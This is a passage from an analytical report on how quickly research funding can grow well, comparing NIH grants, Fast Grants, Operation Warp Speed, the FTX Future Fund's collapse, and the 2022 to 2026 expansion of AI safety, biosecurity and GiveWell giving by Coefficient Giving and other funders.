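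Li and Agha had reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers. So the NIH's reviewers could to some extent tell better proposals from worse ones, and grants further down the list produced moderately less. Gowder describes a similar study of NIH awards to small companies, in which 19 stimulus awards did about as well as 479 ordinary ones or slightly worse, though 19 awards are too few to settle much.

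None of these comparisons covers the Challenge Grants. Park and colleagues left out every project chosen through a competition created for the stimulus, and those competitions received more money than the near misses did. Their encouraging result therefore applies to a funder that already has good proposals it couldn't afford, and doesn't show that a funder can do nearly as well by announcing a new programme and collecting proposals in a hurry.

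### Fast Grants

In early April 2020, a few people outside government found that leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to study COVID-19. They decided to raise money and give it out themselves, and began taking applications about ten days after having the idea. Patrick Collison (the chief executive of Stripe), Patrick Hsu and a third person later described the effort in Future (2021), according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021).

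The Fast Grants application took less than half an hour, and the first decisions came within 48 hours. Later decisions took up to two weeks because reviewers often wanted to see earlier results. An ordinary NIH application takes 200 to 600 days. In 2020, Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, about $190,000 each on average.

The founders had expected a few hundred applications and got 4,000 serious ones in the first week. The total eventually passed 6,000. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on them, so the average application got four to eight minutes of reviewer time in total. Every funded proposal had at least three reviewers, but strong support from one or two could be enough.

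This was possible partly because Fast Grants accepted only scientists who ran their own laboratory or research programme and were already working on COVID-19. Reviewers didn't have to guess whether an applicant could learn a new subject or manage a team, and a university had often checked both. Myers's finding that it is expensive to move scientists to new topics hardly mattered, because these applicants had already started working on COVID-19.

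When the founders later surveyed recipients, about 32 percent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 percent said the work would not have happened without it. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't establish either claim. Recipients were giving their opinion of what would have happened without the grant, and they had reason to be grateful to the people asking. Jacob and Lefgren's results suggest that many could have found other money, and the founders think most might have raised it eventually. The founders' best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner.

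A better test would have compared the scientists who just missed a grant with those who just got one, and measured how many of the rejected projects went ahead anyway and how much later they finished. With more than 5,700 unsuccessful applicants, this comparison would have been possible.

Fast Grants paid several laboratories to track new coronavirus variants, and helped increase this kind of genetic monitoring in the United States about sixfold around the start of 2021. It also supported a team at Yale that showed saliva tests could work as well as nose swabs, when swabs were scarce. It was less successful with drug trials. Scientists could get money in two days, but very few of the trials it funded took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies could take months to approve them.

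It is also unclear how far the method could grow. Fast Grants funded about 4 percent of its applicants. With ten times the money and the same applicants, it would have funded more than 40 percent, and the last of those grants would have been much weaker than the first. A few minutes per application may be enough to spot an outstanding proposal but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

### Paying for vaccines before the trials ended

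Fast Grants did not bring COVID-19 vaccines any sooner, as its founders acknowledge. They credit much of the vaccines' speed to basic research that others had funded earlier. This included work at the University of Texas, funded by three NIH grants, that produced a stabilised version of the virus's spike protein, which both Moderna and BioNTech used.

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's programme to turn such research into vaccines quickly. It began in May 2020 and aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The government committed more than $10 billion to six candidate vaccines. Companies normally wait for trial results before preparing to mass-produce a vaccine, because it may fail, but officials paid them to prepare factories and start production during the trials.

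This was certain to waste some money, but waste of this kind can be worth it. Let C be the cost of a factory, p the chance that the vaccine works, and B the value of having the factory ready as soon as the trial ends. Building early costs C whatever happens. Building late costs pC on average, because nobody builds a factory for a vaccine that has failed. Building early therefore costs an extra (1 − p)C on average and gains pB, so it is better when

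B / C > (1 − p) / p.

If the vaccine has a one-in-five chance of working, the time saved must be worth more than four times the cost of the factory. If the chance is one in two, the time saved only has to be worth more than the factory's cost.

Backing several vaccines makes it much more likely that at least one factory will be useful. If six candidates each have a 40 percent chance of working and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 95 percent, although on average more than half of the factories are wasted. In practice the results were related, because all six vaccines targeted the spike protein. Officials reduced the risk of a shared failure by choosing two vaccines from each of three technologies.

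US regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, and Johnson & Johnson's the following February. The US government had also promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca for its vaccine and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK for theirs, but neither was authorised in the United States. These were bad deals as ordinary purchases, but officials made them to improve the chance of having at least one vaccine early.

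The economists Castillo, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues estimated the value of that time in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021). They put the worldwide benefit of capacity for 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course. Adding capacity for another billion courses would complete widespread vaccination more than four months sooner and be worth $576 to $989 per course, much less than the average, as diminishing returns would predict. Governments were paying only $6 to $40 per course, so even the lowest estimate was about 14 times the highest price.

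Castillo and colleagues also argued that governments should pay for capacity as well as doses. A company with a small factory can fill an order for 100 million doses by taking longer, while the last buyer in the queue gets nothing for months.

These figures come from a model of how much harm each month of the pandemic did, so they don't measure how much time Operation Warp Speed saved. We can't observe how long vaccines would have taken without it. Pfizer, the first company to get authorisation, took no US government money for development, though a government order worth nearly $2 billion reduced its risk. But with harm on this scale, the programme would have been worth its cost even if it had saved only a little time.

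Money also did less to speed up the parts that depended on people. In early 2021 workers at a plant in Baltimore ruined up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine by contaminating them with material from AstraZeneca's. Inspectors found that the plant's operator had not trained its staff properly. Vaccination was also slow at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then.

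### What differed between the episodes

The table separates the stimulus money for proposals that reviewers had already read from the Challenge Grants, because the two worked so differently.

| Episode | People | Target | How long the money lasted | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH doubling | Laboratories took on many newcomers | Mostly topics that scientists chose | Grew for five years, then stayed flat | Ordinary peer review |
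| Stimulus, earlier proposals | Teams with a project ready | Projects that had just missed funding | About two years | Already complete |
| Challenge Grants | Anyone with a suitable idea | Fifteen broad areas | About two years | About five months |
| Fast Grants | Scientists already working on COVID-19 | Useful COVID-19 research | One grant | Two days to two weeks |
| Operation Warp Speed | Drug companies and their contractors | A vaccine that passed its trial | Until delivery | Officials chose a few candidates |

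The cases differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them how much each difference mattered. The availability of skilled people seems the most important. Fast Grants and the stimulus money for earlier proposals both paid people who could begin almost immediately, while the laboratories that grew during the doubling relied heavily on newcomers. The mistakes in Baltimore are what Penrose would have expected from a firm that has to train many people quickly.

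A clear target makes it safer to spend before knowing what works. Officials could fund six vaccines because they would learn from a trial within months which ones to keep. AI safety research can seldom be tested that quickly, though biosecurity work sometimes can, for instance when an engineer tests a new respirator.

Whether one-off funding does damage depends on what it pays for. After paying for a vaccine, a government can stop spending without putting scientists out of work. Many Fast Grants recipients had a university post to go back to when the money ran out. Staff at a new AI safety group usually don't, so a one-year grant to hire five people is more like the NIH doubling than Fast Grants, however quickly the funder approves it. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant for the university to save and use to support laboratories when growth stops. A foundation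 could do the same for its grantees, but it would make fewer grants now.

Speed of review is the easiest of these things for a funder to copy. Fast Grants and the Challenge Grants both rejected about 96 percent of their applicants. The 6,000 Fast Grants applicants spent at most 3,000 hours in total on its half-hour form, or about 12 hours per grant made. If each Challenge Grants application took 50 hours, applicants spent well over 1,000 hours per grant. Other funders may have to spend longer than four to eight minutes reading each application, because every Fast Grants applicant already ran a laboratory and was working on the problem.

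## How fast funders of catastrophic-risk work grew, 2022 to 2026

The FTX Future Fund tried to be nearly as quick as Fast Grants while accepting a much wider range of people and projects. It launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and supported anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion.

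By mid-June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, or nearly $9 million a week (FTX Future Fund, 2022). About $20 million of this went to AI and $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes. Another $34 million went to the effective altruism movement, for activities such as conferences and student groups.

### Three ways to give money away quickly

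The fund treated its first year as a test of different ways to give. Its open call gave anyone three weeks to apply. Its regranting programme gave people outside the fund their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked their choices for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Staff also found some projects themselves.

| Route | Grants | Total | Average grant | The fund's own verdict in June |
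|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | Somewhat worse than expected, and slow |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | The most exciting of the three |
| Found by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | As expected, but hard to expand |

The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund decided on most of them within about two weeks. The process took staff twice as long as they had hoped, mainly because they debated borderline cases at length. They probably could have skipped many of those debates. First reviewers gave about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, and these led to roughly 61 of the 69 grants. Another 390 or so scored 4 or 5 and led to only a handful.

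The fund had hoped to attract founders who were new to its causes, but most of the promising applications came from people already working on them or already in effective altruism. This is consistent with Myers's research on medical scientists. A commenter on the fund's report had a simpler explanation, that three weeks is too short for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. The fund also asked for projects that could grow very large. It wanted them to start small and grow once they were working, but it got requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

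The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme began with 21 regrantors (*The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, 2022) and had more than 100 about six weeks later. The fund's staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on it as on the open call, though it isn't clear whether this counted the regrantors' own time. The programme was better at finding small projects than at moving large sums. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for it, but by June more than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant.

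### When the money disappeared

The fund had awarded $160 million by September 2022. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned on the 10th. They wrote that the fund would be unable to honour many promised grants, according to Fortune (2022). An unnamed source in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* put the unpaid promises at about $90 million. If so, a large share of the money never reached the people counting on it. One of them, Korbinian Kettnaker, had to leave his PhD programme at Cambridge, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

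Some organisations that had been paid then had to return the money. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* relays a finding that by May 2024 the bankrupt company's lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group. Some people with grants under $50,000 also received letters asking for repayment. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, reports in *EV updates* that it repaid all $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. The deadline for new claims has since passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though people outside the United States who received large grants may still face a small risk.

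All of this happened because the source of the money failed, and it doesn't show that the fund chose bad projects. The collapse didn't make Kettnaker's research any worse. Some grantees were better than others at vetting donors, which is a different skill from vetting projects. The research organisation MITRE and the statistics website Our World in Data turned down Future Fund grants because of warning signs they wouldn't describe.

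There is much less evidence about how well the fund chose its grants. In June its staff thought that few of the regrants looked wasteful, and that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of them, by value, on their own judgment. But they were judging their own work after less than four months, before most projects could have produced much. They had planned a systematic review for October, and the fund ended in November.

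### A higher bar after the collapse

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited FTX grantees who had lost their funding to apply for replacement money. It said it would judge them by the same standard as everyone else, and that it expected this standard to rise. A grantee that failed to find new money might therefore have met the standard a month earlier.

The bar had to rise because much of the field's expected money had vanished, while the number of people seeking grants kept growing. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and a source of Moskovitz's fortune, had also fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism until it had worked out a new bar. Open Philanthropy describes how it did this:

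1. Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months in these areas, along with some made by FTX's funds. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first million dollars can do more good than the next.
2. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its money for these areas had to last 20 to 50 years.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and checked how much it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
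4. They chose a cut-off that left room for spending to roughly double before it would use up the money within about 20 years.

About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, clearly passed the new bar. Another 30 percent would pass under certain conditions, such as taking little staff time to investigate. The remaining 30 percent would fail. Open Philanthropy said this didn't make the failing grants bad, which is fair, because a grant worth making when there was a second rich funder may not be worth making when there is only one. The exercise was close to an audit of the fast growth of 2021 and 2022. But Open Philanthropy published only these totals and left the FTX grants out of them, so they can't be used to judge whether the Future Fund chose better or worse than Open Philanthropy did.

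### Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy's total giving probably grew little between 2022 and 2024. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023) puts its 2022 grants at over $650 million. Berger's later letter puts the 2025 total at over $1 billion, up by more than half from 2024.

Growth in AI safety and biosecurity has been much faster. The figures in the table come from Coefficient Giving and are commitments, not payments.

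| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its yearly AI commitments are on course to rise sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The available assets of Good Ventures, its largest funder, rose by roughly 50 percent between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), so its donors' growing wealth doesn't explain most of the increase.

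The speed seems to have surprised even Berger. In March he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more to existing ones. He preferred to build organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028, even if that meant slower growth in 2026.

By September, Coefficient Giving was doing both. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, a new AI alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The grant was nearly as large as the whole AI portfolio in the first column of the table. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

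Staff have also pushed existing grantees to ask for more, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, compared with less than $9 million a year over the previous four years.

These multi-year grants make the growth look steeper than it is. If the average grant lasts two years, $1 billion in commitments pays for $500 million of work a year. That would still be a large increase, but the groups doing the work would have more time to hire.

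Coefficient Giving also spends less time investigating each grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and staff have removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. If staff can identify those grants reliably, skipping steps should do little harm. The risk is greatest with new organisations that have no record to check.

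### Coefficient Giving's reasons for hurrying

One of Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for urgency is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says her forecast has moved earlier because of rapid technical progress, AI that can write software with little help, the revenue growth of AI companies and her daily use of AI. She is unsure of the date and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives later. That makes the grants safer choices, but it doesn't settle when to fund them, because a project worth doing in either case can still be better done later.

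The second reason is that new philanthropic money may be coming. Like Leicht, Coefficient Giving wants organisations to start growing before the money arrives. This reason holds even if no catastrophe is near, but it depends on other donors giving, and Coefficient Giving says it can't tell how much will come or when.

Coefficient Giving has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that focuses on what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The organization's other AI teams divide their work among a range of possible arrival dates.

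### Other funders

Several other funders also expect to give much more to AI safety in 2026: Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors; Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money; Schmidt Sciences, which belongs to Eric and Wendy Schmidt; and Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method of choosing grants.

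The table covers AI safety only, and many of the figures are rough. Staff numbers are from the summer of 2026, and the last column divides expected giving by the number of staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Staff | 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own expectation | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled | 13 | $27 million |
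| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate from its early grants and overall plans | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan | 8 | $13 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range of $20–40 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate | 2 | $10 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | Estimate | 2 | $10 million |
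| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | First half of the year, doubled | 1 | $6 million |

The $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 comes from adding up its public grants and covers more kinds of work than the $351 million in the earlier table.

Together these funders gave about $540 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times as much. The true totals are somewhat lower because the rows overlap. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons, for example, and some funders make grants through others. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so the field still depends heavily on one organisation and one couple's fortune.

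### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

In May 2026, a team leader at Coefficient Giving wrote in a post that AI safety was bottlenecked by a shortage of grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

This was a job advertisement, so its writer had a reason to make the work sound important. The staff figures in the table make the claim plausible but don't prove it. Coefficient Giving's average of $14 million per person working on AI is well below $30 million, but some of those people presumably don't investigate grants. The figures also vary too widely across funders to show how much one person can handle. SFF hires temporary evaluators who aren't in its staff count, and two people at the OpenAI Foundation can give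 away $250 million if they make very large grants.

The benefit of a new grantmaker who moves $30 million is much smaller than $30 million. Suppose that without her the money would wait a year and then go to equally good projects. With a 7 percent return and a 10 percent hazard rate, the delay reduces the money's value by about 4 percent, or $1.1 million. With a 20 percent hazard rate, the loss is $4.3 million. That would still justify a very large salary. The benefit would be greater if she found projects nobody else would have found, and smaller if she handled renewals a colleague would have had time for.

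One commenter found the shortage hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that he thought could each spend another $10 million well. He had also worked for SFF, which hires people for a month or two to give away millions based on fairly simple judgments. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

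The team leader gave several reasons why good organisations might still need money. Some are waiting for Coefficient Giving's staff to look at them, or had their last grant too recently for anyone to check whether they can now use more. Those cases support the claim about staff. But other organisations could do some good with more money, though not enough to meet the bar for funding, and hiring more grantmakers wouldn't change that. Others want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, so they need a different donor.

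He also said that most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and active grantmaking, while SFF almost entirely chooses among applications. This is the strongest part of his reply, because two people could agree on how many grants an evaluator can read in a month and still disagree about the shortage if one of them wants evaluators to spend that time looking for founders.

Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned. One staff member said grantmakers needed about six years of experience. The team leader disagreed and named four people he had hired straight from university or during or just after graduate school, but said he could take on only so many such hires without more experienced managers. Penrose described the same limit on the growth of firms. A commenter noted that all four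 had been to Harvard or Oxford, so Coefficient Giving may also be worsening the shortage by looking in too few places.

Berger planned to hire about 70 people across all of Coefficient Giving in 2026. By his comparison, it already gives away more money and makes more grants per employee than most other large foundations. A few foundations move much more money per employee, largely by giving it to other grantmakers. He doubts that this saves much, since somebody still has to do the work.

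### What GiveWell's lower bar reveals

GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective programmes in global health, is growing just as fast, though it isn't trying to prevent a near-term catastrophe. It directed $397 million in 2024 (GiveWell, 2025) and $418 million in 2025, and expects to direct close to $1 billion or more in 2026 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Its research team has grown from 38 people to 79 over two years.

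If GiveWell gave $1 billion, each of its researchers would account for about $13 million, close to the figure for Coefficient Giving's AI staff. But GiveWell says a lack of money is what limits its giving. Its giving rose by only 5 percent in 2025, while its research team was expanding, and is likely to more than double in 2026, when it has far more to give. Hiring more staff wasn't enough to increase giving much, though it probably allowed GiveWell to use the extra money when it came.

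GiveWell measures programmes against a fixed benchmark for how much good a dollar does. It sets its funding bar where it expects to have enough money for every programme that clears it, and in 2026 it lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times. It thinks this could add about $90 million in grants, or about 9 percent of the total in a year when it grants $1 billion.

The lower bar means GiveWell expects the last dollar it spends to do a quarter less good than before. If the good done grew with the square root of spending, going from $418 million to $1 billion would cut the value of the last dollar by 35 percent. GiveWell lowered its bar by less than that, but this doesn't show that returns in global health fall slowly, because a larger staff can find more good projects and cuts to government aid have left new gaps to fill. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half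 of 2026 went directly to needs created by those cuts. GiveWell may also have to lower its bar again.

The new bar doesn't measure what the average dollar achieves, as GiveWell says it expects most of its grants to do much better than 6 times the benchmark. The bar also doesn't separate the effect of growing quickly from the effect of being larger. If GiveWell had taken five years to reach $1 billion, it might have kept the bar at 7 or still lowered it to 6. And the bar is a forecast, so a programme that GiveWell expects to do 6 times as much good as the benchmark may turn out to do 3 or 12 times as much.

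Funding those projects isn't necessarily wasteful either. GiveWell expects a lot of new money to enter global health, which would make a dollar saved for later less valuable, so the lower funding bar may be right.

Most of GiveWell's new money comes from Coefficient Giving. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for the coming year. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, about as much as GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving also halved its bar for global health, returning it to its 2022 and 2023 level, which is why Launchpad Funds applicants faced a lower bar than Forbes India had reported.

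Coefficient Giving's new bar is about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, so moving a dollar from its least valuable health grants to GiveWell's would do about a third more good, as long as GiveWell's bar stays at 6. Coefficient Giving wants to move enough money to bring the two bars closer together. Giving through GiveWell also takes little of Coefficient Giving's staff time, and vaccination teams and malaria nets are easier to add than the research and advocacy it funds elsewhere.

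The plan depends on money that other donors haven't given yet. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes this future funding as equally likely to be much larger than the organization expects or to be low or zero. Coefficient Giving prefers to act now and correct course later. Open Philanthropy did correct course within about two months of FTX's collapse, by raising its bar for funding. But a charity that has hired staff and moved into new regions can't shrink as easily as a funder can raise its bar.

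### What is known about the quality of the 2026 grants

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a numerical bar for AI safety like the one it has for global health, so outsiders can't see whether it lowered its standards as its budget grew. It says it still turns down many good proposals and cares more about doing good than about how much it gives away. It treats the growth in its giving as a sign that it is finding more projects worth funding, but giving would also grow if staff had lowered the bar or become worse at spotting weak projects.

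Coefficient Giving's announcements about its expansion include no evaluation of the 2026 AI or biosecurity grants, no count of those that failed, and no comparison between grants that staff approved quickly and grants they investigated for longer. This is unsurprising, since much of the money went out only in August, but it means the announcements provide no direct evidence of whether the extra money was well spent or wasted.

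Grantees' growth is also weak evidence. Epoch AI's new budget shows that Coefficient Giving trusts it, and a tripled staff would show that it can recruit, but neither would show that its research had become three times as useful.

Berger gives a better example from 2019, when his organisation granted $250,000 to a small student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and says more than 80 percent of its former participants work full time on AI safety and security. It accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so some participants would probably have found such jobs anyway. Berger discloses that his wife works there. MATS is a good argument for making early grants to people who might build something large, but its growth took about seven years, and nobody could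 have known after the first year how it would turn out.

One commenter on the recruiting post said Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI, made long before the current expansion, looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. One bad grant is weak evidence about a portfolio of hundreds, but the commenter rightly suggested that the funder examine in public what went wrong. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, the chief executive of Fortify Health, an Indian nutrition charity, says he expects Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell to be a superb grant. His praise needs some discounting, because he says he isn't neutral and Coefficient Giving lists $10.2 million for Fortify Health among GiveWell's recent recommendations.

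Under the invented rule from the two-year example, growing Coefficient Giving's AI budget from $351 million to $1 billion would lose about $300 million worth of work if the adjustment cost is 0.25, and $60 million if it is 0.05. The difference is larger than the whole 2025 budget for biosecurity, and nobody has measured which adjustment cost is closer to the real one.

Funders could start measuring now. A commenter on the Future Fund's report suggested comparing funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out, as Fast Grants could have done, or deciding some close cases at random. An easier method, suggested by Open Philanthropy's 2023 ranking, would be for staff to rank the 2026 grants today, write down what they expect from each, and ask people who didn't make the grants to rank them again in two years.

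Several people who commented on the 2023 ranking asked Open Philanthropy to publish it. Staff from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, two organisations it might have covered, said they were happy for others to see where their organisations had placed, even if the result was bad. Another commenter offered the same for the Atlas Fellowship but changed his mind because he thought people would misread the tiers and argue about them unproductively. A funder could avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of its grants that met expectations without naming the grants.

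A funder can check within months whether a new group has hired the people it promised to, and whether they came from outside the field or from other safety organisations. Judging whether the research was worth paying for will take longer. Redwood's new grant runs until about 2028 and Epoch AI's until about 2029, so a donor who expects the most important decisions in 2027 will have to set her budget before knowing how either grant turned out.
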